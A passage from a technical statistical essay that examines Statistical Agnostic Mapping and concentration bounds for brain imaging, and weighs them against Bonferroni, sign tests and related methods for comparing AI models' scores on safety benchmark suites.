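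Massart's finite-class lemma bounds the Rademacher complexity. Many classifiers make exactly the same errors on a given set of people, so only the number N of distinct error patterns matters. In the form that SAM uses, the bound is 2√(log N / n). The proof replaces the exponential of the largest of N sums with the total of all N exponentials, a step much like the union bound. The Bonferroni correction has one term for each suite, whereas Massart's lemma has one for each error pattern within a single region and does not depend on the number of regions.

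Putting the pieces together gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Δₙ ≤ 4√(log N / n) + √(log(1/δ) / (2n))

This bound is too loose to be very useful. Even if the class has only two error patterns, the penalty for 417 people is 22.3 percentage points, which would lower a fitted accuracy of 80% to a corrected 57.7%. In practice, SAM uses one of two other penalties.

### Vapnik's penalty and the tighter one

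The first comes from Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory. It measures a class of classifiers by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension h, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A cut-off on one feature can give two points all four combinations of labels. It can't label three points patient, control, patient in that order, so h is 2. In general, linear classifiers on d features have h = d + 1. The penalty is

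Δ = √([h(log(2n/h) + 1) − log(δ/4)] / n)

Both versions of the SAM paper misplace the brackets, so that h also multiplies −log(δ/4). In Burges (1998), *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, and in the later paper by Jiménez-Mesa and colleagues, h multiplies only the first part. The proof also supports this version, because the term with h is the logarithm of a limit on the number of error patterns, (2en/h)^h, while δ enters only once, as the accepted probability of failure. For 417 people, one feature and δ = 0.05, the correct formula gives 21.0 points and the misprinted one 23.4.

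Gorriz and colleagues prefer a tighter penalty:

Δ = √([(d − 1)log(n + 1) + 2 + log(1/δ)] / (2n))

With one feature, the first term of the bound is zero. For n = 417 and δ = 0.05, the rest is √((2 + 2.996)/834), or 7.7 percentage points, slightly more than a third of the value from Vapnik's bound.

The tighter penalty has the form of a union bound over error patterns. By Hoeffding's inequality, each of N classifiers has at most an exp(−2nt²) probability of doing better on the sample than in the population by t or more. Setting N × exp(−2nt²) equal to δ gives t = √([log N + log(1/δ)] / (2n)). To find N, Gorriz and colleagues use a theorem that a flat boundary through the origin can divide n points in at most 2(n + 1)^(d − 1) ways.

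Substituting this count gives log 2, or 0.69, where the published formula has 2, probably by mistake. Gorriz and colleagues write that the penalty stays below 10 points for 500 people and one or two features, but for two features this is true only with log 2. Jiménez-Mesa and colleagues, who use the exact count, report a penalty of 6.65 points for 417 people, which also matches log 2. The calculations below use the published formula, which is the more cautious of the two.

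With one feature, N is 2, because one classifier labels everyone with a positive value a patient and the other does the reverse. The tighter penalty is then Hoeffding's inequality with a Bonferroni correction for two classifiers.

The count is this small only if the cut-off is fixed in advance, but a standard support vector machine fits the cut-off to the data. With 417 people, a free cut-off can produce 834 different patterns, and the same calculation then gives 10.8 points. Those patterns also depend on where the people in the sample fall, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to them directly. Vapnik's penalty allows for a free cut-off, which is one reason it is larger.

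The count also treats the feature as fixed, but partial least squares has already used the diagnoses to choose weights for hundreds or thousands of voxels. A penalty with d = 1 doesn't account for that search. The shuffled-label tests by Jiménez-Mesa and colleagues suggest how much this can matter. The average fitted accuracy was 56.4% when they extracted the features again after each shuffle, but 51.8% when they extracted them once from the original data and then shuffled the labels. In that dataset, the penalty of 8.7 points was still enough to bring the 56.4% average below 50%, but the derivation doesn't guarantee this for regions with thousands of voxels.

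### The final test

SAM does not declare a region significant as soon as its corrected accuracy passes 50%. It applies a z-test as well, whose statistic in the journal version is

z = (corrected accuracy − 0.5) / √(0.25/l)

where l is the number of regions. (The usual test of a proportion has the number of people there, and with l the bar falls as the analyst adds regions.) For 116 regions the standard error is √(0.25/116), or 4.6 points. The test is one-sided at the 5% level, so z must exceed 1.645, and the corrected accuracy must exceed 50 + 1.645 × 4.64, or about 57.6%. Adding back the penalty of 7.7 points gives the accuracy that the classifier needs on the fitted data, about 65.4%, or 273 of the 417 people.

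The main text of the journal version instead describes a test that compares each region's corrected accuracy with the average over all regions, and it mistakenly swaps the labels of the two hypotheses. The published maps use the test against 50%, which is in the appendix.

The number of people affects the result only through the penalty, as the fitted accuracies that a region needs at different sample sizes show:

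| People | Tighter penalty | Accuracy needed | Vapnik's penalty | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.4 points | 80.0% | 53.3 points | Impossible |
| 100 | 15.8 points | 73.4% | 39.5 points | 97.1% |
| 200 | 11.2 points | 68.8% | 29.1 points | 86.8% |
| 417 | 7.7 points | 65.4% | 21.0 points | 78.7% |

With 50 people and Vapnik's penalty, even a perfect classifier would fail. As the sample grows, both penalties shrink towards zero, but the accuracy needed never falls below 57.6%. A region from which a classifier can identify patients 56% of the time would almost never appear on the map, however large the study. A t-test has no such minimum, since with enough people it will detect any difference. This helps explain why SAM's maps changed so little between 200 and 417 people while SPM's kept growing. The two methods therefore disagree partly about how large a difference must be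 to count, which is separate from the correction for multiple comparisons.

Jiménez-Mesa and colleagues replaced the z-test with a permutation test. They shuffled the labels 1,000 times, refitted the classifier each time, and counted how often it did as well on shuffled labels as on the real ones. In this version the penalty does not affect significance, because subtracting the same number from every accuracy leaves their order unchanged. For the 246 people in the mutation study, the p-value was 0.002 whether the test used no penalty, the tighter penalty or Vapnik's.

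### Cross Upper-Bound Validation

Gorriz, Martin Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Is K-fold cross validation the best model selection method for machine learning?*, applied the same idea to cross-validated error. In K-fold cross-validation, the analyst splits the people into K groups, typically ten, fits a classifier to all but one group, tests it on the group left out, and repeats this until every group has been the test group once. The resulting error rate avoids the optimism of testing a classifier on the data used to fit it, but it varies a great deal in small samples. In one simulation where the true accuracy was about 90%, about half of the simulated laboratories, with 20 observations each, would have found more than 95% and the other half around 85%. Two laboratories can also get different results from the same data if they split it differently.

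Their method, Cross Upper-Bound Validation, adds a concentration bound to the cross-validated error and declares an effect only if the total is at most 50%:

cross-validated error + Δ ≤ 0.5

There is no z-test afterwards. The bound also differs from the two in SAM. It belongs to a family called PAC-Bayesian bounds, which treat the classifier as a random draw from a distribution that the analyst may choose after seeing the data. The further this distribution lies from a reference distribution fixed beforehand, the larger the bound. Let R be the observed error, N now the number of people, D the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions (a standard measure of how much they differ), and η the accepted probability that the bound fails. For a constant λ greater than ½, the bound is

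true error ≤ R + [R + (2λ²/N)(D + log(1/η))] / (2λ − 1)

For a linear classifier, D is half the sum of its squared weights, reduced somewhat if the method randomly switches some of the weights off. The analyst uses whichever λ makes the bound smallest. With that choice, a little algebra reduces the whole rule to

R ≤ 0.5 − √([D + log(1/η)] / N)

With 417 people again, η = 0.05, and D set to 2 only for illustration, the cross-validated accuracy must be at least 60.9%. This is lower than SAM's 65.4%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because cross-validated accuracy is usually lower than fitted accuracy.

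The proof of the bound does not quite cover this use. It assumes that λ is fixed in advance, so choosing the best λ after seeing the data requires a small additional correction. The theorem also uses the classifiers' error on the sample they may have been fitted to. Substituting the cross-validated error usually makes the rule stricter, because that error is usually higher, but the theorem does not justify the substitution.

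A more serious difficulty is that Gorriz and colleagues use η both for the probability that the bound fails and for the 50% limit on the error, and they set it to 0.5. Taken literally, this means the bound has to hold only half the time, which lowers the accuracy needed in the example from 60.9% to 58.0%. They state that η is not the significance level of a classical test, so readers cannot conclude from a positive result that the risk of a false finding was at most 5%.

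The method can also miss real effects. In one set of simulations, each group consisted of two separate clusters, and the differences between the groups were medium to large. Cross Upper-Bound Validation detected the difference in two of the three cluster arrangements once the sample exceeded 50, but did not detect it in the third at any sample size up to 500. The method can only detect differences that its classifier can use, and a straight boundary cannot separate every such arrangement.

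Gorriz and colleagues compare their bound to the Bonferroni correction and random field theory because it is also meant to prevent excess false positives. The bound depends on the number of people, the classifier's weights, its observed error and η but, unlike a Bonferroni threshold, not on the number of comparisons. An analyst who tested 116 regions would therefore hold each one to the same standard as if it were the only region tested.

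## Does the brain-imaging method control the family-wise error rate?

Statistical Agnostic Mapping (SAM) kept the family-wise error rate close to the stated level in its developers' simulations. Its derivation does not guarantee this, because it limits the error in each region separately. That result depends on the developers' data, brain atlas and feature extraction method, so it may not hold in other uses.

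### False positives among healthy controls

Gorriz and colleagues tested the method on 228 healthy people from the Alzheimer's dataset. They repeatedly drew two groups at random from these people and looked for differences between the groups. Everyone was healthy, so any significant region was a false finding, and the share of comparisons with at least one such region estimates the family-wise error rate. The 48,000 comparisons come to 1,000 for each combination of four procedures, three sample sizes (50, 100 and 228 people) and four significance levels (0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10%). The published results are a graph and a description in words:

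| Procedure | Unit tested | Rate of false findings |
|---|---|---|
| SAM with Vapnik's penalty | Region | Often below the stated level |
| SAM with the tighter penalty | Region | Close to the stated level at every sample size |
| SPM with family-wise correction | Voxel | Often below the stated level |
| SPM without correction | Region, if at least 25% of its voxels pass at 0.001 | Far above the stated level |

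With 1,000 comparisons, an estimated rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, which is small enough to rule out a serious failure in these settings. But 1,000 comparisons are too few to check the 0.1% level, where a well-calibrated method would produce only one false finding on average. The comparisons also share subjects. At the largest sample size, every comparison split the same 228 people differently, so the results describe one dataset.

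Gorriz and colleagues conclude that SAM is less conservative than family-wise correction of p-values. Gorriz had already made this claim in the 2019 preprint, which contains no comparisons between healthy groups. The simulations support a narrower claim, that SAM with the tighter penalty is less conservative than SPM's voxel-wise maps corrected by random field theory. With Vapnik's penalty, SAM was over-conservative too. The poor result for uncorrected SPM isn't evidence against family-wise correction, because uncorrected SPM doesn't use it.

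The two methods also involve very different numbers of tests. At the 5% level, a Bonferroni correction requires a difference of 3.5 standard errors for 116 regions and 5.6 for 2.1 million voxels. Random field theory lowers the voxel threshold, but SPM must still correct for many more chances of a false finding than SAM. SAM's advantage could therefore come entirely from testing fewer, larger units. A fairer comparison would have compared SAM with one ordinary test per region, using a Bonferroni or Holm correction for 116 tests.

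Gorriz and colleagues also ran 64,000 comparisons of Alzheimer's patients with healthy controls, in balanced samples of 50 to 300 people. The share of the 116 regions that were significant stayed almost constant across sample sizes with SAM but grew with sample size with SPM. They call this share the true-positive rate and regard a constant rate as the right behaviour. But nobody knows which regions truly differ, so the rate counts every significant region as a correct finding, and more false findings would raise it.

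The simulations with healthy people establish at most weak control, which means that the chance of any false finding stays within the limit when no region differs. Strong control means that it stays within the limit even when some regions do differ, as in any real study of patients. *GLOW* (2026), which presents another method for finding regions in brain images, shows that a method can have weak control without strong control. With no effect present, its method produced a false finding in 4.8% of 1,000 simulations on one kind of image and 5.1% on another. When the researchers added effects to the images, stronger effects made regions without any effect come out significant more often.

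SAM is less exposed to this problem because it tests each region against 50% using only that region's data, so a real difference in the hippocampus should not make an unaffected region more likely to pass. All the simulations used the same dataset, atlas and feature-extraction method, which is a greater weakness in the evidence.

### The missing division of δ

SAM's penalty has a probability δ, usually 0.05, of being too small in any one region. If the penalty failed in each of 116 independent regions 5% of the time, it would fail in 5.8 regions on average, and in at least one region in 99.7% of studies. Dividing δ by the number of regions would correct for this through the union bound, as in the Bonferroni correction, but neither version of the SAM paper does so.

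Dividing δ by the number of regions would have raised the penalty only a little, because the penalty depends on δ only through log(1/δ). With 417 people, replacing 0.05 by 0.05/116 raises the tighter penalty from 7.7 to 10.8 points. An analyst could then declare a region significant whenever its fitted accuracy exceeded 60.8%, with no further test, and the family-wise error rate would be at most 5% if the assumptions behind the penalty hold. For 116 regions, SAM's threshold is higher, at 65.4%, because its z-test adds 7.6 points to the undivided penalty.

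This slack explains how SAM could control the family-wise error rate without dividing δ. It also makes the observed rate surprisingly high, since about 1 in 20 of the simulated comparisons at the 5% level contained a false finding. With 228 people, a region needs a fitted accuracy of 68.1% to count as a finding. Suppose that each region's feature and cut-off are fixed in advance and the classifier chooses only which group goes on which side. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, the chance that any of the 116 regions reaches 68.1% by luck is then at most about 1 in 13,000. Letting the classifier choose the cut-off as well hardly changes this when the groups are equal in size, because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic then limits its accuracy and has nearly the same tail probability.

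The most likely explanation is partial least squares, which uses the group labels to weight voxels, because the penalty doesn't account for this. Slack in the threshold lowers the error rate, while optimism from the weighting raises it. The two effects roughly cancelled out in these simulations, but the derivation doesn't guarantee that they will in general. A more flexible feature-extraction method would raise the fitted accuracies without raising the penalty.

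Results from Jiménez-Mesa and colleagues show that the penalty can be far too small. They split 229 healthy people at random into two groups many times and fitted a classifier each time. True accuracy was 50% by construction, but fitted accuracy averaged 59.3%. Subtracting the tighter penalty of 9.0 points left an average of 50.3%. If the penalty worked as derived, the corrected accuracy would exceed 50% in at most 5% of the splits. The 50.3% average suggests that it did so in about half of them. Their classifier was more elaborate than SAM's. A neural network compressed the data from each of ten regions before partial least squares, and the classifier then combined the ten results. The penalty was calculated for a single feature and did not account for the compression or the combination.

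Jiménez-Mesa and colleagues nevertheless report a family-wise error rate of 4.4% for the permutation test they used in place of the z-test. This is weak evidence for two reasons. The classifier gave one overall result for each split, so there was no family of tests. They also obtained the rate by ranking each of the 1,000 shuffled results against the same 1,000 results. About 5% of any set of numbers fall in its own lowest 5%, so the rate was almost certain to be near 5%.

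Few outsiders have commented on SAM's error control. The project page that Gorriz and colleagues maintain quotes a reviewer who says SAM estimates activation maps "without employing multiple testing correction". The description is accurate, and later papers by Gorriz suggest that a correction is still necessary. Gorriz and Suckling (2020), in *A connection between the pattern classification problem and the General Linear Model*, used the bound voxel by voxel and wrote that this "clearly needs the multiple-comparison correction". They lowered the significance level to 0.001, which makes the test at each voxel stricter but doesn't control the family-wise error rate. With about a million voxels and no real differences, tests at that level would produce about 1,000 false findings on average.

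In *A hypothesis-driven method based on machine learning for neuroimaging data analysis*, Gorriz, Martin Clemente and colleagues (2022) called Bonferroni and random field corrections over-conservative but used random field theory to set the threshold for their own method. The simulations of Cross Upper-Bound Validation, the 2024 method, don't show that it controls the family-wise error rate either. Its false-positive rate stayed below 5% in all of Gorriz and colleagues' simulations without an effect, but each of those simulations tested a single difference between two groups.

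### A threshold that falls as regions are added

SAM's z-test, as printed, makes the lack of a family-wise guarantee worse. Its standard error, √(0.25/l), depends on the number of regions l and not on the number of people, so the corrected accuracy a region needs to pass the test falls as the atlas is divided into more regions. Family-wise control requires it to rise, because each added region is another chance of a false finding.

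The table shows the accuracies needed with 417 people. The last column gives the fitted accuracy needed if an analyst divided δ by the number of regions and dropped the z-test.

| Regions | Corrected accuracy SAM needs | Fitted accuracy SAM needs | Fitted accuracy needed with δ divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | 57.6% | 65.4% | 60.8% |
| 232 | 55.4% | 63.1% | 61.2% |
| 348 | 54.4% | 62.1% | 61.4% |
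| 464 | 53.8% | 61.6% | 61.6% |

At 464 regions the two rules happen to coincide. With more regions, SAM would be more lenient than the rule that divides δ, and the z-test would no longer make up for the missing division. An analyst who tested only one region would need a corrected accuracy of 132%, so even a perfect classifier would fail. Gorriz and colleagues say the normal approximation in the test needs at least 20 regions, but how good it is should depend on the number of people.

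They also tried finer atlases, dividing each of the 116 regions into two, three and four parts (the other three rows of the table), and compared patients with healthy controls again. The maps were broadly similar. They noted that the method became more sensitive with more regions but might also produce more false positives. A falling threshold would have both effects. Smaller regions contain fewer voxels, which should reduce the optimism from partial least squares and offset part of the increase in false positives. The comparisons between healthy groups used only the 116-region atlas, so they provide no estimate of the family-wise error rate for the finer ones.

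The test they ran may have differed from the printed formula. For the hearing experiment, they refer to a significance test for a proportion with n = 84, which is the number of scans they kept, while the atlas has 116 regions. If 84 was the denominator, the corrected accuracy had to exceed 59.0% instead of 57.6%. But 84 may only be the size of the experiment. The descriptions of the Matlab software on the project page and at MathWorks do not specify the denominator either.

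Using the number of people would make the test more sensible, but it still would not be a family-wise test. The Alzheimer's comparison would then require a corrected accuracy of 54.0% whether the atlas had 116 regions or 464. For 228 people with features fixed in advance, the theoretical limit on the family-wise error rate would rise from 1 in 13,000 to about 1 in 450, still far below the 1 in 20 observed in simulation.

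### SAM applied to safety suites

Gorriz and colleagues did not design SAM for benchmark scores, so applying it to the running example is only an illustration. In each suite, models A and B answer the same 200 items, giving 400 responses, each labeled safe or unsafe. Instead of a classifier that separates patients from controls, the evaluator uses a rule that guesses that model A wrote a response if it is safe and model B if it is unsafe.

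Let p_A and p_B be the two models' safe rates. The rule is right on a share p_A of A's responses and a share 1 − p_B of B's. Each model wrote half of the responses, so

accuracy = [p_A + (1 − p_B)] / 2 = 0.5 + (p_A − p_B) / 2

The accuracy is 50% plus half the difference in safe rates. A difference of 6.8 points, the Bonferroni threshold for 40 suites, gives an accuracy of only 53.4%.

For 400 responses and δ = 0.05, the tighter penalty is 7.9 points. With 40 suites in place of 116 regions, the z-test adds 13.0 points. For SAM to report a difference, the rule therefore has to be right on 70.9% of the responses, which requires the safe rates to differ by about 42 points. If B responds safely to 90% of the items, A can lead by at most 10 points, so SAM could never find A safer. Because 42 points is about 20 standard errors in the running example, SAM would also almost never report a false difference,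 and it would be far more conservative than Bonferroni on these data.

The z-test accounts for 26 of the 42 points. Because of the z-test, the threshold also moves in the wrong direction as suites are added:

| Suites | Difference SAM needs | Difference Bonferroni needs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89 points | 5.5 points |
| 40 | 42 points | 6.8 points |
| 160 | 29 points | 7.6 points |

SAM would not be competitive even without the z-test, because the penalty alone requires a difference of 15.8 points, or 20.8 if the evaluator divides δ by 40 to obtain a family-wise guarantee.

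In brain imaging, part of this penalty corrects for the optimism introduced by fitting a classifier to the data. A safety comparison doesn't need that correction because nothing is fitted to the scores. The scoring rule is set before either model answers, and the evaluator decides in advance that a safe response counts towards A. Without the term that allows for a choice of classifier, the undivided penalty would require 12.2 points instead of 15.8.

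The guessing rule also ignores the pairing, treating the 400 responses as unrelated although they are 200 pairs of answers to the same items. In the running example, the standard error of the difference in safe rates is 2.1 points with pairing and 3.0 without it. SAM's penalty is looser still because it has to cover labels as unpredictable as coin tosses, which vary much more than labels that are safe about 90% of the time. With coin-toss labels, the standard error would be 5.0 points.

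A complexity penalty would be useful if an evaluator trained a classifier to tell the two models apart by the text of their responses. The classifier could succeed because one model writes longer answers or apologizes more often. High accuracy, even after a valid correction, would show that the models respond differently, but not that either is safer.

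## Is a concentration bound less strict than Bonferroni on the same benchmark results?

A concentration bound is usually stricter than Bonferroni on suites of 200 items. The standard learning-theory bound for a fixed set of averages is a Bonferroni correction applied to Hoeffding's inequality instead of a normal approximation, and Hoeffding's inequality requires much larger gaps. A bound that accounts for how similar the averages are can sometimes be less strict than Bonferroni, but only when they are very similar.

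### The finite-class bound

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give the standard bound in its usual form. Let F be a finite set of functions, each of which gives every item a score between 0 and 1, and let |F| be the number of functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the set satisfies

true average − sample average ≤ √(log(|F|/δ) / (2n))

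For a single function chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same expression with 1/δ in place of |F|/δ, so covering all |F| functions only replaces δ with δ/|F|. With 40 functions and δ = 0.05, the bound on each average may fail with probability at most 0.05/40, or 0.00125, which is the Bonferroni level. Both proofs use the union bound. Maurer and Pontil state the result for functions evaluated on one shared sample, but the union bound doesn't require a shared sample, so the result also holds for 40 suites with separate items.

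An evaluator who switches from Bonferroni to this bound therefore keeps the correction and changes only the estimate of the tail probability in each suite. The Hoeffding threshold grows slowly with the number of suites, which appears inside a logarithm. The Bonferroni threshold under a normal approximation grows just as slowly, because the tails of the normal distribution shrink so fast. Going from one suite to 40 raises the normal threshold from 4.2 to 6.8 points and the Hoeffding threshold from 19.2 to 27.2, so Hoeffding's inequality is stricter for one uncorrected suite than Bonferroni with a normal approximation is for 40.

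The evaluator chooses how to estimate the tail probability in each suite and, separately, how to count comparisons whose results are related.

### Thresholds in the running example

The first choice, the tail estimate, matters a great deal. The figures below all use the Bonferroni level of 0.00125 and differ only in that estimate. As before, each suite has 200 items, the models disagree on 18 of them, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.3.

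The exact sign test uses only the items on which the models disagree. If the models are equally safe, each disagreement is as likely to favor A as B, so the number that favor A has the same distribution as the number of heads in 18 fair coin tosses. A split of 16 to 2 has a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1 + 18 + 153)/2¹⁸, or 0.00131, which is slightly above the threshold of 0.00125. The evaluator therefore needs a split of 17 to 1, a gap of 8 points.

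This test uses no approximation, but it is conservative because the p-value changes in large steps. A 17-to-1 split has a p-value of 0.00015, so with exactly 18 disagreements in every suite, the family-wise error rate would be at most about 0.6%. Holm's procedure is slightly less conservative. Once two other suites have been found significant, it compares the next p-value with 0.05/38, or 0.00132, which makes a 16-to-2 split significant.

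Bernstein's inequality takes account of the variance as well as the range of the scores. Maurer and Pontil give a version that they derive from a related inequality by Bennett. Let v be the variance of the paired differences and L = log(2/0.00125), or 7.38. If the true gap is zero, no paired difference lies more than 1 from its mean, and the threshold is

√(2vL/n) + L/(3n)

The first term depends on the variance and comes to 8.1 points. The second allows for rare large differences and adds 1.2, for a total of 9.4 after rounding. For a confidence interval, the true gap could take any value, so a paired difference could lie up to 2 from its mean. This doubles the second term and raises the total to 10.6 points.

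The evaluator would also have to know v. When the models are equally safe, v is the share of items in the whole population on which they disagree, and nobody knows that share exactly. Even with v known, the inequality is too conservative. With 18 disagreements the gap cannot exceed 9 points, so Bernstein's inequality would miss a split of 18 to 0, whose exact p-value is below 1 in 100,000.

Empirical Bernstein bounds replace the true variance with the sample variance V and add a larger second term to pay for estimating it. For paired differences, Maurer and Pontil's version gives

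√(2V log(4/0.00125) / n) + 14 log(4/0.00125) / (3(n − 1))

The number 4 arises because the gap can be in either direction and, in each direction, either the average or the variance can be misleading. With 200 items, the two terms are 8.5 and 18.9 points, so most of the threshold comes from not knowing the variance. The second term shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the Hoeffding threshold shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so the empirical bound improves relative to Hoeffding's as suites get larger.

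| Tail estimate | 200 items | 2,000 items | What it needs besides independent items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 6.8 points | 2.2 points | Enough items for the approximation |
| Exact sign test | 8.0 points | 2.3 points | Scores of safe or unsafe only |
| Bernstein | 9.4 points | 2.7 points | The true variance |
| Hoeffding | 27.2 points | 8.6 points | Scores with fixed limits |
| Empirical Bernstein | 27.4 points | 4.6 points | Scores with fixed limits |

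The sign test figure for 2,000 items assumes 180 disagreements, which have to split at least 113 to 67. An evaluator would need about 1,150 items per suite with the empirical Bernstein bound, or about 3,150 with Hoeffding's inequality, to match the 6.8 points that the normal approximation gives with 200 items.

For responses scored only as safe or unsafe, the exact sign test is the best of the rigorous options. It is valid at any sample size, and on 200 items it requires a gap between the models only about one point larger than the normal approximation does. The concentration bounds are more clearly useful when scores are graded, such as a harm rating between 0 and 1, because the sign test would then show which model does better on more items, and that may not be the model with the better average.

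### Rare unsafe responses

A bound that is valid at any sample size matters most when unsafe responses are rare, as they are for many current models. Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks of 100 items and found that 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every item right, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width.

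Suppose a model responds safely to all 200 items in a suite. The normal approximation then implies that its unsafe rate is exactly zero. Valid methods give upper limits above zero. At 95% confidence, the limit is 8.7% from Hoeffding's inequality, 4.3% from the empirical Bernstein bound, and 1.5% from an exact binomial calculation.

The normal approximation can also produce false findings. Suppose B gives ten unsafe responses and A gives none. The gap is 5 points, and the standard error estimated from the paired differences is 1.5 points. This gives a p-value of 0.0012, which is significant after a Bonferroni correction for 40 suites. The exact sign test gives a p-value of 2/1,024, or 0.0020, the chance that ten coin tosses all land the same way. This is not significant after the same correction. If all the disagreements favor the same model, the sign test needs at least 11 of them to reach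 significance at the Bonferroni level.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for small benchmarks. In their simulations of paired comparisons, a Bayesian method that used the pairing had close to the right coverage even with few items, while the normal approximation and the bootstrap had coverage that was much too low. These results do not establish a family-wise guarantee, because Bowyer and colleagues averaged the coverage over many randomly drawn true scores, whereas Bonferroni requires a p-value that is valid whatever the true scores are. They also tested confidence levels only up to 99.5%, and a Bonferroni correction for 40 suites requires 99.875%.

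### Learn then Test

Concentration bounds and Bonferroni can be used together, for example by computing p-values from Hoeffding's inequality and then correcting them for multiple testing. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) introduced the general method. It chooses a setting for a trained model, such as the confidence an image classifier must have before it reports an object, so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit.

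The analyst first lists the candidate settings and gives each one the null hypothesis that its error rate exceeds the limit. A concentration inequality then gives a valid p-value for each hypothesis, and the analyst applies any procedure that controls the family-wise error rate, such as Bonferroni. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting whose null hypothesis is rejected meets the limit, so the analyst can use the same data again to choose among them.

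Each safety suite takes the place of a setting. To get a p-value from Hoeffding's inequality, the evaluator computes 2·exp(−ng²/2), where g is the observed gap and n is the number of items, and replaces any result above 1 with 1. For a 6.8-point gap on 200 items, the formula gives 1.26, so the p-value is 1. The same is true of every gap below 8.3 points on 200 items. These p-values are valid, but using them discards nearly all the evidence in a suite of this size.

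Angelopoulos and colleagues use the sharper Hoeffding–Bentkus inequality, which works well when the limit is close to zero. Suppose a developer wants to claim that model A's unsafe rate is at most 5% on each of several named suites, and 1 of A's 200 responses on one suite is unsafe. The p-value for that suite is 0.44 by Hoeffding's inequality, 0.0010 by the Hoeffding–Bentkus inequality and 0.0004 by an exact binomial calculation. The last two are below the Bonferroni threshold for 40 suites. The Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value is also valid for graded scores, for which the exact calculation is not available.

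The sharper inequality does little to lower the threshold for a comparison between two models, which is still about 26 points in the running example. The inequality gives a tighter bound when scores have a fixed range and an average near one end, because their variance must then be small. But a paired difference ranges from −1 to +1, and when the models are equally safe it averages zero, the middle of that range, so the bound has to allow for the largest possible variance.

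The third step allows procedures less strict than Bonferroni. In fixed-sequence testing, the evaluator puts the suites in order before seeing any results, tests each one at the full 5% level, and stops at the first that shows no significant difference. A false finding can occur only if the evaluator reaches the first suite on which the models are equally safe and wrongly finds a difference there. A valid test makes that mistake at most 5% of the time. With a normal approximation, each suite needs a gap of only 4.2 points, but one unlucky result near the start prevents any further findings.

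Starting from several points in the order reduces this risk. With four starting points, the evaluator tests at 0.05/4, or 0.0125, and needs 5.3 points. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that fixed-sequence testing detected much more than Bonferroni in their experiments, with one starting point or several. But their candidate settings had a natural order, and neighboring settings gave similar results. Safety suites have no natural order, so an evaluator would have to guess from earlier models which suites are most likely to show a difference.

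They also describe a more flexible scheme, sequential graphical testing, in which the evaluator decides in advance how to divide the 5% among the hypotheses and where each one's share goes if it passes. For example, an evaluator could give most of the 5% to hypotheses about the weapons and privacy suites, and pass it on to less important suites only after one of those hypotheses passes.

### Averages that resemble one another

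The second choice is how to count related comparisons. The union bound applies the same correction to 40 copies of one average as to 40 unrelated averages. Rademacher complexity, which appeared in the derivation of the brain-imaging method's penalty, can be used to make the correction smaller for copies.

A concentration bound can improve on Bonferroni only when the averages come from the same items, such as when 40 versions of a model are tested on a single suite or 200 responses are scored by 40 different criteria. Suites with separate, independent items have independent sampling errors, so there is no correlation for the bound to use.

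Let R be the Rademacher complexity, this time without the absolute value in the earlier formula. It is the average match between random signs and whichever function matches them best. With probability at least 1 − δ, no sample average is further from its true value, in either direction, than

2R + √(log(2/δ) / (2n))

The second term is 9.6 points for 200 items and δ = 0.05, and it is the same for one average or a million. The number of averages matters only through R. If all 40 functions are identical, there is nothing to choose between, and the match with random signs averages zero. The total is then 9.6 points, exactly what Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single average, whereas the union bound gives 13.6. (These figures are for one model's score, between 0 and 1. For paired differences, whose range is twice as wide, they double.)

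At the other extreme, Massart's lemma limits R to √(2 log 40 / 200), or 19.2 points, and the total rises to 48.0 points. The bound is loose when the functions differ because symmetrisation puts a factor of 2 in front of R.

The worst case is too pessimistic for most data. *Sharper convergence bounds of Monte Carlo Rademacher Averages through Self-Bounding functions* (2021) describes Massart's lemma as the standard approach but notes that a direct estimate from sampled sign vectors is often much sharper. If 40 model versions each respond safely to 90% of the 200 items and their failures are unrelated, R is about 4.6 points instead of the worst-case 19.2. The total is then 18.8, still well above the union bound's 13.6.

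The concentration bound is less strict than the union bound only if R is below 2.0 points. If each version responds safely to 90% of the 200 items, any two versions would have to disagree on fewer than about 7. Successive versions of one model might well be that similar, but models from different developers probably would not be. A real estimate of R would also need a margin for sampling error, which these figures leave out.

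Arlot, Blanchard and Roquain (2007), in *Some nonasymptotic results on resampling in high dimension, I*, avoid the factor of 2 for normally distributed data. One of their motivating examples is magnetoencephalography, a brain imaging method in which each observation is a map of activity at about 15,000 points, and the activity at different points is strongly related. Unlike Statistical Agnostic Mapping, their method has a proven guarantee that covers all the points at once.

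The concentration bound's threshold has two main parts. The first estimates, from resampled data, how large the largest error is on average. The second is the ordinary normal margin for a single average. Only the first part depends on the number of comparisons, and it is small if the comparisons largely repeat one another.

If the 40 comparisons in the running example share their items and the paired differences are treated as normal, the concentration bound gives a threshold of about 9.6 points for unrelated comparisons, against 6.8 for Bonferroni. For identical comparisons its threshold is about 6.1 points, which is lower than Bonferroni's but well above the 4.2 that would be enough. In simulations by Arlot and colleagues, their thresholds were also lower than Bonferroni's when correlations were strong and somewhat higher when the averages were close to independent.

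An analyst who does not know how strong the correlations are cannot compute both thresholds and use the smaller one, because each has its own chance of failing. Using α/2 for each would be valid but stricter than necessary. Arlot and colleagues prove that, for normal data, the analyst needs to set aside only a small part of α, so the combined threshold is very close to the smaller of the two. This is probably the best argument for using a concentration bound in a benchmark comparison, since the analyst loses almost no power when Bonferroni turns out to be better. In their simulations, however, thresholds taken directly from the resampled distribution of the largest error, the idea behind max-statistic resampling, were generally less conservative than the concentration thresholds.

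### Reusing one suite across model versions

The methods so far assume that the evaluator fixes the comparisons in advance. But a developer often tests one version of a model, looks at the score, changes the model and tests again on the same suite. If the early scores had been different, the tenth version would have been a different model. A Bonferroni correction for ten versions does not account for this, because it counts only the models that the developer happened to build.

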